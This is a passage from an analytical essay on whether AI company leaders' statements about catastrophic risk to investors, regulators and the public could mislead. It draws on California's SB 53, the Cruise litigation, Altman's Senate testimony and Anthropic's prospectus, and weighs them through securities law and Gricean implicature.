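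The ban applies to any audience, so it covers what an executive tells customers as well as investors. It also covers exaggeration. If Marcus is right that talk of danger is marketing, a company that made up a danger from its own model to sell shares could break the same law as one that hid a real danger.

The bill (California, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime such as murder or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't cover mass unemployment, so Amodei's differing statements about jobs fall outside the law.

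Before passing the bill, legislators added the exception for good faith and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Anthropic, which supported the bill, took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If the company were found to have misled the public, the loss of trust would probably hurt it more than the fine.

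A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban would make companies avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since silence in interviews is safer than a statement a court might find misleading. The exception for good faith should reassure executives who give honest estimates. Large developers also can't avoid the subject altogether, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models. But the commenter's worry is reasonable for interviews and speeches, where the public has heard the frankest statements so far.

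### Records for different readers

AI companies now have to write about the same risks for several audiences. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn that courts may compare what a company tells regulators with what it tells investors and the public. All three are partners at Cooley, one of the law firms that Semafor named as advising OpenAI on its share offering.

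Their main example is Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what had actually happened. Investors sued, and the court compared the public statements with the regulatory record. In March 2025 it let key claims proceed, finding the gap large enough for the investors to argue that the statements were false and that Cruise knew it. The court had not decided whether those claims were true.

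Cruise's choice of words mattered too. The court let investors sue over "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, but not over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. Similarly, an AI executive who tells investors that his company reports incidents across "all" its systems could be in trouble if it has told a regulator that the process covers only one family of models.

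Pao and colleagues advise companies to check that their statements agree, which would help every audience. They also recommend plain, nontechnical language in public, because courts are less likely to measure it against a definition. This is sensible legal advice, but it unfortunately discourages leaders from giving dates or probabilities, which a future plaintiff could test, and favors statements that their company takes safety seriously, which carry little legal risk.

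The new records could also give researchers some of what they lack. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. These summaries resemble Exxon's internal memos, except that the company knows an official will read them. The state keeps them confidential, so outsiders will probably see them only through a lawsuit or a leak.

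### Altman's answer about jobs

When Blumenthal guessed that Altman's 2015 warning about humanity's existence referred to unemployment, Altman talked about jobs in reply. Someone labelling the transcript would have to record that he took no position on extinction, although he had accepted the possibility in front of venture capitalists that January. The two answers are closely matched, but one pair isn't enough to show a habit.

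Altman doesn't appear to have lied, since he probably believed everything he said about jobs. But people assume an answer addresses the question. By replying only about jobs, Altman implied the senator had guessed correctly, which probably misled senators who knew nothing else about his views.

It is unclear whether Altman meant to mislead. He may have answered only the last part of a long question, as nervous witnesses do. After Marcus objected, Altman knew his answer was incomplete and added only part of what was missing, but that is weak evidence that he meant to mislead.

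Altman's answer was almost certainly legal. Like Bronston, he said nothing clearly false, and it was up to the senators to press him. SB 53 didn't exist yet. It might not have applied anyway, because it covers risks from a company's own models, and Altman's 2015 line was about superhuman machines in general.

### The frontier promise

Counting can't help with the allegation that Anthropic's founders promised not to push the capabilities frontier, because there is no transcript to label. A founder lied if he said that Anthropic would never release the most capable model while already planning to release it.

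On Saul's view, deliberately letting a recruit hear a promise in vague words would usually be no better than lying, so investigators may not need to recover the exact words. They could ask several early recruits what they came away believing and look for signs that the founders knew. An email in which a recruit thanked a founder for promising to stay behind OpenAI would be good evidence if the founder did not correct the misunderstanding. Grice's rule would also count against the founder, because someone choosing a job because the company seems cautious needs to know the exceptions.

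The legal position depends on who heard the assurance. Federal securities fraud law covers the sale of any security, so the complaint of a backer who bought shares because of a half-truth would at least fall under it. A recruit who took only a salary would need to rely on a different law. If a founder made the same assurance today, SB 53 might apply, since staying behind the frontier is arguably a way of managing catastrophic risk. Without better evidence, the tests can't settle whether the founders deceived anyone.

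### The prospectus and the pacing essay

Amodei called for the industry to slow down within weeks of Anthropic telling investors that it needs frequent releases, so the dates match well. The speakers match less well, because one is a chief executive and the other is his company. A researcher couldn't count the two statements as answers to the same question, because one is about the whole industry and the other is about Anthropic's business.

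Grice's rule also supports calling this a difference of emphasis. Both audiences were told something they needed to know: investors that safety might cost them money, and readers of the essay that most of the plan depended on other companies.

The harder question is whether Anthropic could tell shareholders only that advanced AI "could pose" existential risks, when Amodei had publicly given odds of disaster. ExxonMobil has complained of a similar gap between its accusers' statements. In a 2018 court filing, it pointed out that San Mateo County, California, was suing oil companies over a 93% chance of a devastating flood before 2050. But the county had told investors in 2014 and 2016 bond offerings that it was "unable to predict" whether such flooding would occur, according to Legal Newsline.

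Anthropic did better than the county because it named the danger instead of claiming ignorance. But an investor could still argue that "could pose" was a half-truth from a company whose chief executive had put the odds at one in four. Anthropic could reply that the figure was already public, that it was one man's guess, and that it covered AI in general and more outcomes than extinction. That reply would probably succeed under securities law, and it might also succeed under SB 53, since a forecast about AI in general isn't clearly a statement about Anthropic's own models.

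The reply is weaker under Grice's rule, because a prospectus is a place to tell people what could go wrong, and most readers would want to know that the man running the company thinks disaster is a serious possibility rather than a remote one.
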